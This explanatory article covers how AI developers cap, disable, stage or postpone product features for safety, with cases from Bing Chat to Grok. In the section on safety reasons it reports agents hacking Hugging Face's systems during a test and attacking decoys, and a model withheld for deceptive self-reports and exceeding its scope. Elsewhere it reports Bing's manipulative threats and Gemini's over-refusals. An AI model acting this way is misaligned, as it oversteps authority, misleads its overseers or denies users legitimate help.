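# When AI developers limit or withhold product features for safety reasons

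## What it means to hold back a feature for safety

AI developers sometimes limit what their products do, or who may use them, and give safety as the reason. A company may end a chatbot conversation after a set number of messages, block a program from naming strangers in photographs, offer a new model only to chosen customers, or delay a launch. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, citing the danger that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. By April 2026, leading companies were increasingly restricting their most capable models, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's summary of a TIME article.

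A restriction is any deliberate limit that a developer puts on who may use a product it could offer, or on what that product does. This definition depends on the difference between a model, which is the trained network that turns a request into an answer, and a product, which is that model together with the filters, accounts and screens through which people reach it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold the same underlying model as two products in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scores far ahead of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing working attacks on software. Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its safeguards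 send those tasks to Opus 4.8.

Those results come from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable 5 is 319 pages long, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers training data, biological and cyber capabilities, threat modelling and safeguards. System cards are often the most detailed public account of a restriction, but the company that imposed the restriction also writes the card.

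### Four forms of restriction

A usage cap limits how long, how often or with how much text someone can use a product. It differs from the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens, or fragments of words. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which 922,000 can be input, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. When the material no longer fits, many systems compress it and discard what seems least important, according to SiliconANGLE. Developers choose to set usage caps below this technical limit. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per session.

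A disabled capability is something the underlying model can do but the product refuses to do or lacks. A softer version is the fallback, in which the product passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable currently sends biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The user still gets an answer, with a label showing which model wrote it. There is no fallback for attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning.

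Staged release and tiered access both give some people access before, or instead of, others. In a staged release, the developer makes a system available in steps, with each step depending on what the last one showed. Tiered access gives users different capabilities depending on who they are and what they need them for, and it can be permanent, whereas a staged release is meant to end. Developers often combine the two in cybersecurity, where they may open a defender-first window by giving selected defenders a capability before the public. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a vetted programme called Daybreak, through which the company now offers a specialised hacking model. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a separate "trust-based access" scheme for its life-science model.

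Postponement means moving a launch back or calling it off. Outsiders find this form the hardest to check, because a product nobody has used leaves little evidence and a company with an unfinished product has an incentive to describe the delay as a safety measure. A postponement can also begin well before there is anything to launch. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

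### Where a limit sits

The deepest place to set a limit is in the model's own training. Developers reward the model for refusing certain requests until it tends to refuse them wherever it runs, but this tendency doesn't guarantee refusal. OpenAI tests it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model past its limits. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

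Developers add a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags those that look dangerous. The classifiers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 check every request and everything else the model reads, including stored memory, search results and attached files, so a user can trigger a block with words they never typed. Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad", which means accepting some false refusals (legitimate requests that the system blocks or downgrades by mistake). At launch, more than 95% of sessions were unaffected, according to The Decoder. That average doesn't reflect the experience of a virologist, whose ordinary work falls almost entirely inside the flagged area. Developers can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology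 blocks by about 85% in August 2026, two months after launch.

A limit can also be part of the interface, the app or web page where people type, such as a message counter or a missing button. Businesses usually bypass the app and use the application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The same safeguard can work differently in the app and the API. If OpenAI's monitor flags Astra as possibly exceeding its instructions, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. When a request is blocked, Anthropic's apps switch to the weaker model by default, but API customers have to set up that fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request ends without a switch.

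Account tiers set limits according to who is using the product. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models, each with looser classifiers than the public gets, under a scheme announced on the company's *Project Glasswing* page (2026). Tiers can also tighten limits, as when OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk.

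Lastly, a developer can switch off a product or feature in particular countries. Governments can also block products in their own countries. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexualised fake pictures of real people.

Nearly all of this assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters, run them and alter them, and nobody can recall them. According to Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer can no longer monitor or slow the use of a downloaded copy, revoke access to it, update its safeguards or retire it. The download doesn't include the classifiers and account checks on the developer's servers. It does include the model's trained refusals, but these can be removed cheaply. Toh and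 Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. They also acknowledge that open weights have real benefits, including private use on one's own machines, independent auditing and less dependence on a few companies. Because an open-weight release can't be reversed, a developer might hesitate longer over it than over a hosted one. OpenAI gave that reason for holding back an open-weight model in 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

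### Limits that have other causes

Many limits on AI products have nothing to do with safety. The most common cause is the cost of computing. OpenAI charges twice as much for input and 1.5 times as much for output on any GPT-6.2 Astra request above 272,000 input tokens, which discourages long documents as a cap would. Anthropic planned to charge subscribers by use for Fable 5 until it had enough capacity to include the model in ordinary plans. Other limits protect copyright owners, and protect developers from lawsuits, such as when a chatbot declines to reproduce a whole novel or the words of a song.

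Regulation is harder to classify, because a government may act for safety reasons when the developer would have preferred to sell. In June 2026 the United States put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the discovery of a jailbreak technique. The models came back on 1 July with a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic imposed this restriction itself, but under pressure from the US government.

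Commercial advantage is the hardest motive to separate from safety, because a single limit can serve both. Fable falls back to a weaker model on a narrow set of tasks involved in building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training on many machines at once. Anthropic lists this limit among its safeguards, next to those for malware and virology. Its terms also forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models (WinBuzzer, 2026). The limit may slow the spread of a dangerous technology, and it certainly withholds help from Anthropic's rivals. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch, when they found the limit in a paragraph of the system card. The way the limit works doesn't show which purpose mattered more to the company.

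A practical way to classify these limits is by what would lead the developer to lift them. A limit that exists to save money should end when the developer has more computing capacity, while one that exists for safety should end when safeguards improve or evidence shows that the danger was smaller than feared. If the developer keeps a safety limit despite such evidence, it probably had other reasons besides the one it stated.

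### Three kinds of safety reason

"Safety" covers three different worries, which call for different remedies. One is misuse, where the danger comes from the user. Misuse is hard to prevent because many abilities are dual use, meaning they serve both harmful and beneficial ends. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Defenders and attackers may send the model the same request for such a list, whether to repair the flaws or to exploit them. Drug design and toxicology pose the same problem in biology. Developers often can't tell the purpose from the request, so they try to learn something about the person making it, which is why tiered access is so common in cybersecurity and biology.

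Another worry is harm to the user. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every night isn't trying to harm anyone, so checking professional credentials would be pointless. The usual remedies are usage caps, age limits and changes in how the model talks. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently for users under 18. One objection to restrictions of this kind, which mostly doesn't apply to the others, is that the person being protected may not want the protection and may be an adult.

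The remaining worry is misbehaviour by the model itself, when an honest user gives it a legitimate task and it exceeds its authority. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then built decoy targets into the test's hardest tasks. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Astra never did. Vetting customers does little against this danger, because the most trustworthy hospital or bank gets the same model as everyone else. The developer has to train the behaviour out, watch the model at work and stop it, or withhold it from release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI withheld Astra in September 2026. The model had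 done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of staying within authorised scope and reporting its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Developers increasingly plan for misuse by people and misbehaviour by models together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats the two under one heading for released products. The pairing makes sense for hacking, where a capable model could do similar damage whether a criminal is using it or it is acting on its own.

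### Cases from 2019 to December 2026

The reasons in the table are those the developers gave.

| Date | Developer and product | Form | Stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | Staged release | Misuse: deceptive text | Full model public since Nov 2019 |
| Feb 2023 | Microsoft, Bing chatbot | Usage cap | Misbehaviour in long chats | Loosened from the following week |
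| Feb 2024 | Google, Gemini pictures of people | Disabled capability | Inaccurate depictions | Returned in steps from Aug 2024 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, open-weight model | Postponement | More safety tests before an irreversible step | Released Aug 2025 |
| Nov 2025 | Character.AI, open-ended chat for under-18s | Disabled capability | Harm to the user | Company in bankruptcy since Oct 2026 |
| Jan 2026 | xAI, Grok image generation | Tiered access: paying users only | Misuse: sexualised deepfakes | Countries that blocked Grok readmitted it by 2 Feb 2026 |
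| Apr 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Tiered access, defender-first window | Misuse: cyberattacks | Three access tiers since 6 Oct 2026 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Disabled capability with fallback | Misuse: cyberattacks, bioweapons | Biology blocks loosened in Aug 2026; the rest largely in force |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Postponement, then staged release | Misuse and misbehaviour | Released 3 Sept 2026 with limits on hacking work |
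| Sept 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Postponement: launch cancelled | Misbehaviour | Successor GPT-6.2 released 17 Nov 2026 |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Tiered access | Misuse: cyberattacks | Available through Daybreak |

Four questions apply to each case. Given what the developer knew at the time, would the feature have added enough harm, beyond the harm people could already do, to justify the restriction? What useful work did the restriction prevent, and whose? Did a competitor or an open-weight model offer the same thing anyway? What rule did the developer use to decide, and who else could check it?

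## Caps on conversation length, time of use and context

The rationale for capping conversation length is that a chat can become dangerous as it goes on, even if no single message looks dangerous. The model's behaviour can drift, so that its fortieth answer is worse than its first. The user can also change over weeks of conversations that each seem harmless. The various forms of usage cap don't all address the same danger.

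### Why longer conversations carry more risk

A chatbot writes each answer by processing the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If someone has spent an hour on a bleak role-play, the model processes all of it and tends to continue in the same tone. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an April 2026 article by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists, collects evidence of this drift. It cites an analysis of over 200,000 simulated conversations, in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single one. It also describes a 40-turn OpenAI test on suicide and self-harm, in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as the number of earlier messages rose, while the October version stayed more stable. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. But the October result suggests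 that developers can reduce the problem through training, in which case a cap might be needed only temporarily.

Researchers have found that long context windows can weaken a model's safety training, but Anthropic chose not to shorten its models' windows because users would lose too much.

Harm to the user is slower and harder to see. Morrin and colleagues report that clinicians are seeing a minority of chatbot users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Some of the damage, such as lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people, does not show up in the text of the conversations. In April 2025, a 16-year-old in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. Surveys suggest a link between heavier chatbot use and worse mental health. However, people who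 are already unwell may turn to chatbots more, so the surveys can't show that reducing the time someone spends with a chatbot would help them.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on a customised OpenAI model, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Testers soon published strange conversations in which, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, the chatbot produced despairing monologues, manipulative replies, and threats to harm or sue its supposed enemies. The best-known example was a long session with Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, in which the most disturbing material came late.

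After a week of testing, Microsoft reported in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers that were unhelpful or outside its "designed tone". Microsoft explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. A few testers had chatted for two hours. Microsoft had built a search tool and hadn't fully foreseen that people would use it for "social entertainment".

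On 17 February Microsoft announced the cap in a second post. Users could have up to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and Bing's reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Microsoft cleared the earlier conversation from the model's context. The company said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

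The 1% figure understates how many conversations the cap affected. Even if Microsoft counted questions and replies as separate messages, 50 messages make 25 turns, five times the new limit. Microsoft's post didn't include the number of conversations that ran to between six and 24 turns, which the cap also cut off. The limit was also far below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble. A wide margin is defensible for a two-week-old product that was behaving in ways its maker hadn't expected, but it isn't clear from the published numbers why Microsoft chose five turns over ten.

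Microsoft began loosening the cap within days. On 21 February, it said that it had set the cap in response to "a handful of cases" and that many users wanted longer chats back. It raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, and said it would soon stop counting ordinary searches towards the daily total. It then added a turn counter under each reply so that users could tell when a session was about to end. The limits rose to 10 turns per session and 120 per day on 8 March (Digital Trends, 2023), and to 30 and 300 on 1 June (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). In April 2024, Microsoft removed the limits for business customers who paid for Copilot, the assistant that had absorbed Bing Chat.

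This history fits the view that Microsoft capped conversations because the model was unreliable. When Microsoft raised the cap in March, one of its executives credited engineers' "steady progress with quality of experience". But users' complaints also gave Microsoft a reason to raise it, and the company had talked about confusion and tone more than about harm, so "quality control" would describe the cap about as well as "safety" does. It's also hard to say how well the cap worked, because Microsoft made the chatbot refuse personal questions at the same time, even "How are you?", according to Tom's Hardware. Either change could have stopped the strange conversations.

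Microsoft had a good argument for acting quickly. It said it had opened the preview to outsiders because internal testing would not typically have produced such long and intricate sessions. The cap let the company keep the product running while it worked on the model.

### Character.AI and users under 18

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters, from video-game heroes to supposed therapists. On 29 October 2025 the company said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then they could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company would lower in steps, according to Fortune (2025). Teenagers kept access to other features, such as making videos, stories and streams with characters, according to the *Character.AI* guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

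The decision followed a year of lawsuits. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months in intimate conversations with its chatbots, according to Dupré (2026) in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Other families also sued, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an investigation into Character.AI and several larger companies, Deccan Herald reported. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also cited growing pressure from lawmakers.

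Character.AI's then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, called the ban "the right thing to do". According to Mashable, he cited open questions about chatbots' long-term effects on teenagers and OpenAI's acknowledgement that lengthy conversations can become unpredictable. His reasons match the clinical concern about harm that builds slowly. He gave them after the lawsuits had made teenage users a serious legal risk, and the public record doesn't show which concern led to the ban.

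Reactions were mixed even among the company's opponents. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, said he hadn't seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project called the ban a good first step but said it left the company's design incentives unchanged and ignored vulnerable adults. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, praised the company for setting its own boundaries and compared the ban to age ratings for films and video games.

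The two-hour limit alone would have been a weak protection. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) cites two company estimates of average daily use, 75 minutes and about two hours, so a typical user would hardly have noticed the limit. Limiting hours also does little about harmful content. Dupré and her colleagues at Futurism found characters on the platform that romanticised suicide, and one that discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis line. A teenager could have met such a character in the first ten minutes. Ending open-ended chat deals with both problems, but it takes much more away from teenagers who were using it harmlessly.

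Blake and colleagues' study of 4,172 users of Character.AI's official forum on Discord, a group-chat service, gives some idea of what users lose under such limits. Half were aged 13 to 17. These users talked to characters to calm themselves down, write fiction and try out identities, and 59% had made characters of their own. They were unusually keen, so the findings don't describe every teenager on the platform. Blake and colleagues also note that users of Replika, another companion app, said an update had given their companion a "lobotomy". Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues more generally against blanket bans and age verification. She thinks lawmakers are copying measures that failed on social media, and that parental controls and targeted safeguards would protect children without cutting them off from useful tools.

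The ban also depends on knowing who is under 18. According to The Verge, Character.AI built a model that estimates a person's age from the kinds of characters they talk to and other data. It also hired Persona, an identity-verification company, so that adults could prove their age if the model misjudged them. Garcia called the plan "meaningless without transparency" about how the checks would work. While the company was still preparing the ban, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that the existing system relied on users entering their own date of birth, which they could easily fake.

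A year later, in a court notice of 14 October 2026 described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), state attorneys general wrote that minors could still get around the ban, that it covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and that it doesn't cover the Stories feature. The notice also draws on Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. By March 2025 people had created more than 21.6 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. That is roughly one account in ten, compared with half of the Discord users whom Blake and colleagues studied. The two groups are very different, but the gap is at least consistent with the states' suspicion that many minors had registered as adults. There appears to be no independent test of how many minors still get past the new checks, so evasion remains an allegation.

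The states' other complaint was that the ban is voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it. Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy two days before the notice. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and didn't mention the loss of teenage chat. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, described the new ownership as committed to its safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale still needs a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The states had asked that any buyer restrict open-ended chat for minors and use age checks that go beyond a self-declared birthday. A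 draft sale contract left out all nine of their conditions, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), though the court could still write such terms into its order.

### Recognising danger without ending the chat

A cap stops everyone at the same point, including the great majority who are in no danger. A less restrictive approach is to make the model better at noticing when a conversation is becoming dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes an attempt at this. The company retrained ChatGPT to take account of warning signs from earlier in a conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about signs of serious risk in a user's previous conversations. A separate model writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT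 uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then calm the conversation down, withhold details or direct the person to help.

OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe response in test conversations before and after the changes:

| Test conversations | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
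| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These are improvements over a starting rate that OpenAI didn't publish. If the figures are relative, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% safe responses, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also built the tests from deliberately hard cases, so the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, and they don't show whether fewer people came to harm. The gains can't all be attributed to the summaries either. In a single conversation the model can usually see the earlier messages anyway, so most of the improvement there probably came from the retraining. The results across several conversations are better evidence that the summaries helped.

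Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note about someone's state of mind could make ChatGPT needlessly guarded with that person in later chats. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries, but it didn't report how often the system wrongly treats someone as being at risk. In October 2026, a watchdog group found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens, a related product, didn't work as intended, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

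Stopping a conversation could also hurt someone in distress. Morrin and colleagues raise this concern about hard refusals, where a chatbot abruptly stops engaging once a topic such as suicide comes up, and compare them to a psychotherapist walking out of the room when the conversation gets difficult. Their evidence comes from other kinds of care. Patients whose psychotherapy ends early tend to have worse outcomes, and callers to crisis lines often improve while talking to someone, so a dropped call can interrupt their recovery.

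This evidence is suggestive at best. A chatbot isn't a therapist, and patients who leave therapy early may differ from those who stay in ways that explain their worse outcomes. The psychiatrists write that "None of this proves that any specific chatbot rule is harmful". They don't discuss message caps in this passage, but the worry seems to apply at least as strongly to caps, because a refusal responds to something the person wrote, while a cap can end the conversation at any moment, including just after someone has disclosed a plan to hurt themselves. Developers could make the ending less abrupt by showing a countdown, as Microsoft did, or by letting the conversation continue until the person has reached other help.

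Caps have one advantage over detection, which is that they also apply to users who reveal little in their messages. Safety summaries depend on warning signs in the text. Morrin and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript, because people in very different conditions can write similar words, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

### When the count starts again

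Bing's session cap reset whenever the user opened a new chat. Starting a new chat almost completely fixes the confusion a model can develop as a conversation grows, because it clears the text that caused the confusion. But it does very little for a user who is becoming more isolated or more deluded, since they remember the last conversation and can return to the same subject a minute later.

The daily limit wouldn't have prevented a slow build-up either. At Bing's original allowance of 50 turns a day, someone could send 3,000 messages, about the number in the California case, in 60 days. Under the June 2023 limit, it would take ten days. The nuisance of starting a new session every five turns might have put some people off.

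Resetting a conversation can make harm to the user harder to detect. OpenAI introduced safety summaries because a request that looks innocent in a new chat may look alarming alongside what the person wrote the day before. Clearing the context removes those earlier messages along with the text that confuses the model. A developer that uses short sessions to keep its model's behavior stable therefore needs another way to carry warning signs forward, and storing them reduces users' privacy.

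A daily time limit that covers all of a user's chats, like Character.AI's two hours, comes closer to addressing the problem because it leaves time for sleep and other people. But it still allows 14 hours a week, and it stays the same even if the user is getting worse. Choosing a better limit would require evidence about what happens to people after a chat ends. Morrin and colleagues propose collecting this evidence through supervised experiments that compare different rules for ending conversations. Participants would report how certain they feel of their beliefs and how strongly they want to continue, and researchers would then track their sleep and behaviour.

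## Capabilities switched off: faces, voices and images of real people

Developers can disable one of a product's functions instead of capping how much people use the product. Some of the best-known examples involve real people's faces, voices and bodies. The people at risk often don't use the product and never agreed to its terms.

A developer that sets such a block before launch is acting on a prediction. If the prediction is right, the block prevents harm, but outsiders can't easily tell how much. When a developer imposes a block after something has gone wrong, researchers can count the harm, but people have already suffered it.

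### Faces in GPT-4's vision model

In September 2023 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could answer questions about pictures. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says OpenAI trained the model to refuse three kinds of question about people in photographs: who they are, what their age, race or other sensitive traits are, and anything that can't be determined from the picture, such as who is more dangerous. In internal tests the model refused over 98% of requests to identify someone, and OpenAI reduced its accuracy at naming people to zero.

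The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because its training data included many pictures of them. It couldn't recognise people who seldom appear online, and specialised face-search services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes were far more capable. An unrestricted GPT-4 would therefore have been little help to a stalker trying to identify a stranger on a train, and the added risk to private individuals was probably small in 2023. Privacy law and the danger of biased or wrong answers were better reasons for OpenAI's block. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* reported that the model had misidentified a famous technology executive.

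Limits on describing faces particularly affected blind people. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people with impaired sight, had been testing an app that used GPT-4 to describe photographs from a user's phone. By September 2023 it had 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves, but OpenAI's system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of the description. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes called this "frustrating and disappointing" for users who wanted what a sighted person learns by looking around. It stressed that it was asking for descriptions of faces, not identification, which raised harder legal questions.

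A week later, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was designing safeguards to let the app describe faces without naming anyone. The original block had been broader than necessary, since saying that a man is smiling doesn't reveal his name. OpenAI left harder questions open, including whether a model should name public figures such as Alan Turing and whether blind users should get special treatment. An exception for blind users would give them a feature that other users lack, and someone would have to check who qualified. ID Tech Wire reported that OpenAI was also considering something like Google's opt-out for well-known people, which would put the burden of opting out on the person in the photograph.

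The 98% figure measures only how reliably the block worked on requests OpenAI wanted to stop. The system card has no matching figure for false refusals, so it's hard to weigh the block's protection against any legitimate requests it refused.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI's Voice Engine can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company developed it in late 2022 and announced a small preview in March 2024, but held back a wider release because people could misuse synthetic voices. OpenAI said it would use the tests and public discussion to decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale" (quoted in FlowingData, 2024). That statement didn't include a date or a standard the product had to meet.

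OpenAI withheld only Voice Engine's ability to copy voices; the public was already using the model itself. Voice Engine had supplied the voices for ChatGPT's voice mode since September 2023, and OpenAI had limited it to that purpose because of the risks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. Users could listen to a few preset voices but couldn't add anyone else's. OpenAI doesn't appear to have released voice copying to the general public since the preview, although rivals such as ElevenLabs were already selling it by then.

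Companies in the preview couldn't impersonate anyone without consent, according to *Voice Engine*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum. CDO Magazine reported that OpenAI also used watermarks and monitored how partners used the tool. OpenAI could have offered the public the same terms, but they would have been much harder to enforce. The company can ask a handful of partners how they got a speaker's permission. With millions of users, it would need a way to verify that the speaker had agreed, even when the recording was as short as a voicemail greeting. Consent is easiest to establish when the user and the speaker are the same person, as with patients who want their own voice back after losing their speech. The preview included that use, and it would have been a natural place to begin a wider release.

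OpenAI also recommended teaching the public what AI can do and phasing out voice-based authentication, which uses a customer's voice as a password. A delay gives institutions time to prepare. But if OpenAI waits for them to finish, the release depends on decisions it doesn't control, and the restriction could last indefinitely without anyone deciding that it should.

### Gemini's pictures of people

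Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024 and stopped it from making pictures of people about three weeks later. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke" after the tool misrepresented the race of historical figures. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive" and that the company had paused the feature while it worked on accuracy.

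Google had tuned the model to show a wide range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for a particular historical setting. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Some of this tuning was a precaution. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google had been trying to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, which had produced violent or sexually explicit pictures of real people. Google had therefore switched off the capability partly because its earlier attempts to make it safe had gone wrong.

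Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that Raghavan made extensive testing a condition of the feature's return. Chief executive Sundar Pichai promised staff a better launch process. The pause lasted about six months. In late August 2024 Google began restoring pictures of people, first for paying subscribers and with a new image model, Imagen 3. It still blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and all pictures of children, the subjects most open to abuse.

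It's debatable whether the pause was a safety measure. A picture that gets a soldier's race wrong can insult people and spread false history, but it doesn't endanger anyone the way a cloned voice can. Most of Google's explanation was about accuracy, so "quality control" describes the pause better. It also describes much of Microsoft's reasoning about Bing.

### Grok and sexualised images of real people

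xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owns. In December 2025 xAI gave it the ability to edit images, and users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. The result then appeared publicly in the same thread. Requests exploded after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

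The Times used AI models to classify a large set of these images and then checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, made its own estimate from a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a third count, from an advocacy group.

| Count | Images analysed | What it counted | Share |
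|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The Times put the total at 1.8 million or more, and CCDH at about three million. The estimates differ partly because CCDH also counted men and children, and included anyone in swimwear or underwear. Some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves, so neither total measures how many images were made without consent. CCDH's widely quoted figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children is extrapolated from 101 such images in its sample. The scale isn't in doubt, but the exact figure is uncertain, because sampling error alone would put the true number anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

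The scale of Grok's output suggests that its marginal risk was not low, even though tools for making such pictures already existed. Conger and colleagues compare that output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) attributes the difference to the number of steps involved. An abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the fake in private and publish it somewhere else, whereas Grok did all of this in one public reply.

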